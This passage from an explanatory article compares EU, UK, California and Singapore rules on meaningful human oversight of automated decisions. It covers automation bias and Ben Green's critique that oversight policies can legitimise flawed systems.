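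This wording may be stricter about token approvals than the old text, but the consequences of failing the test are now milder. A company can generally make significant decisions about people by automation alone, but it must tell them about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describing the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions.

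Under the ICO's test, human involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise "real influence" over the decision before it is applied and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In a 2019 post, the ICO said that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. This takes time, although the ICO's wording here sets no minimum. The approvers in the hypothetical L2 design have the authority to refuse an invoice, but with 58 seconds for each one, they may have little real influence.

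The following table applies both sets of rules to a refusal that seriously affects an individual.

| How the company reaches the refusal | EU, Article 22 | UK, 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A person studies the case and decides, using the system's advice | Probably outside the rule, unless the advice determines the outcome as in SCHUFA | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions |
| A person confirms the system's refusal without opening the file | Probably prohibited unless an exception applies | Probably allowed with safeguards |
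| The system refuses, and a person checks a sample later | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, which the sample does not replace |
| The system refuses, and a person reconsiders the case on request | Prohibited unless an exception applies, but the reconsideration is one of the safeguards | Allowed, and the reconsideration is one of the safeguards |

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Having an approver who could refuse but never does would probably be enough to keep a decision out of that category, but ordinary companies could not safely rely on this as a defence.

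The details of the UK test are unsettled. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance published on 31 March. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May, the final version was due in the summer, and a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect before 2027. But in mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

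In October 2026 the regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator's position is that the level of autonomy should be a "deliberate" design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that reflect the risk. A documented autonomy tier could help a company show that it had made such a choice, but not that the approvals were meaningful.

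### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the decisions it produces. Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or hire and dismiss staff. Software that only pays suppliers' invoices is not among them.

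The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, the company that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

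None of this requires a person to approve every decision. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context, so an L3 design could comply with Article 14 and still need an exception under the GDPR. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a watchlist. In most such cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

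Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, which is better than only requiring a human, but awareness is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not require companies to test them with planted errors. A provider could supply clear warnings and a working stop button, and overseers might still miss most mistakes.

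The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed the Act's high-risk duties to give companies more time to prepare. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

### Decisions reserved for people

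Some laws reserve a particular decision for a person, which avoids the question of how much human involvement is enough. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision.

A rule like this fits an L3 design well because it treats approvals and denials differently. The insurer can let software approve treatment unattended and send every proposed denial to a clinician. However, the rule's value depends on how well the clinician reviews each denial, and it sets no minimum review time.

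California has also legislated on dismissals with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Those that rely primarily on one must provide human review, notify the worker and give access to data. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting, as HR Dive reported, that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

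The distinction between sole and primary reliance matters when a manager approves nearly everything the software recommends. That manager is still relying primarily on the software, so an employer cannot escape the law just by adding a signature. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the law required the reviewer to investigate and gather supporting information, such as personnel files, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer could not corroborate the system's output, the employer could not use it.

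That instruction is much clearer than "meaningful involvement" because it directs the reviewer to evidence from outside the system. California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions, whose duties apply from 1 January 2027, take a similar approach. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

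Singapore's government chose guidance over prohibition when it published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises companies to limit agents' autonomy and access to tools from the start and, as FutureCIO reports, to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. These checkpoints resemble the permission lists discussed earlier. The framework also warns about automation bias, according to Fintech News Singapore. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide, so a company does not break a law by ignoring it.

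### Do oversight rules make people safer?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and finds two main problems. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard and keep using a tool it should not have adopted. Blame for a bad decision may then fall on the front-line employee, although senior officials chose the system and set the conditions for the review.

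Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. If people cannot oversee the system well enough, the agency may have to give it up rather than simply remove the people.

Supporters of oversight rules reply that somebody must remain answerable for a decision. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said of the Uber case that a computer "should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so serious. The rules also let people appeal. A driver can explain that a closed road forced a detour, a fact that may be missing from the data used by both the software and a reviewer. Because appeals can add information that routine approval lacks, evidence that approvers miss errors does not show that appeals are useless.

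The reply is more convincing about appeals than about approvals. A named approver makes it easier to assign responsibility, but that has limited value if the approver had no time to read the file. Appeals, however, help only people who know about the decision and have the energy to contest it.

Green's demand for evidence could easily extend to private companies, although he wrote about governments and a company has no electorate to approve its software. A lender could be required to test its approvers with planted errors and show that they catch wrongful refusals before counting their review as a safeguard. None of the rules described here clearly requires that test, and much of Green's criticism will still apply until one does.
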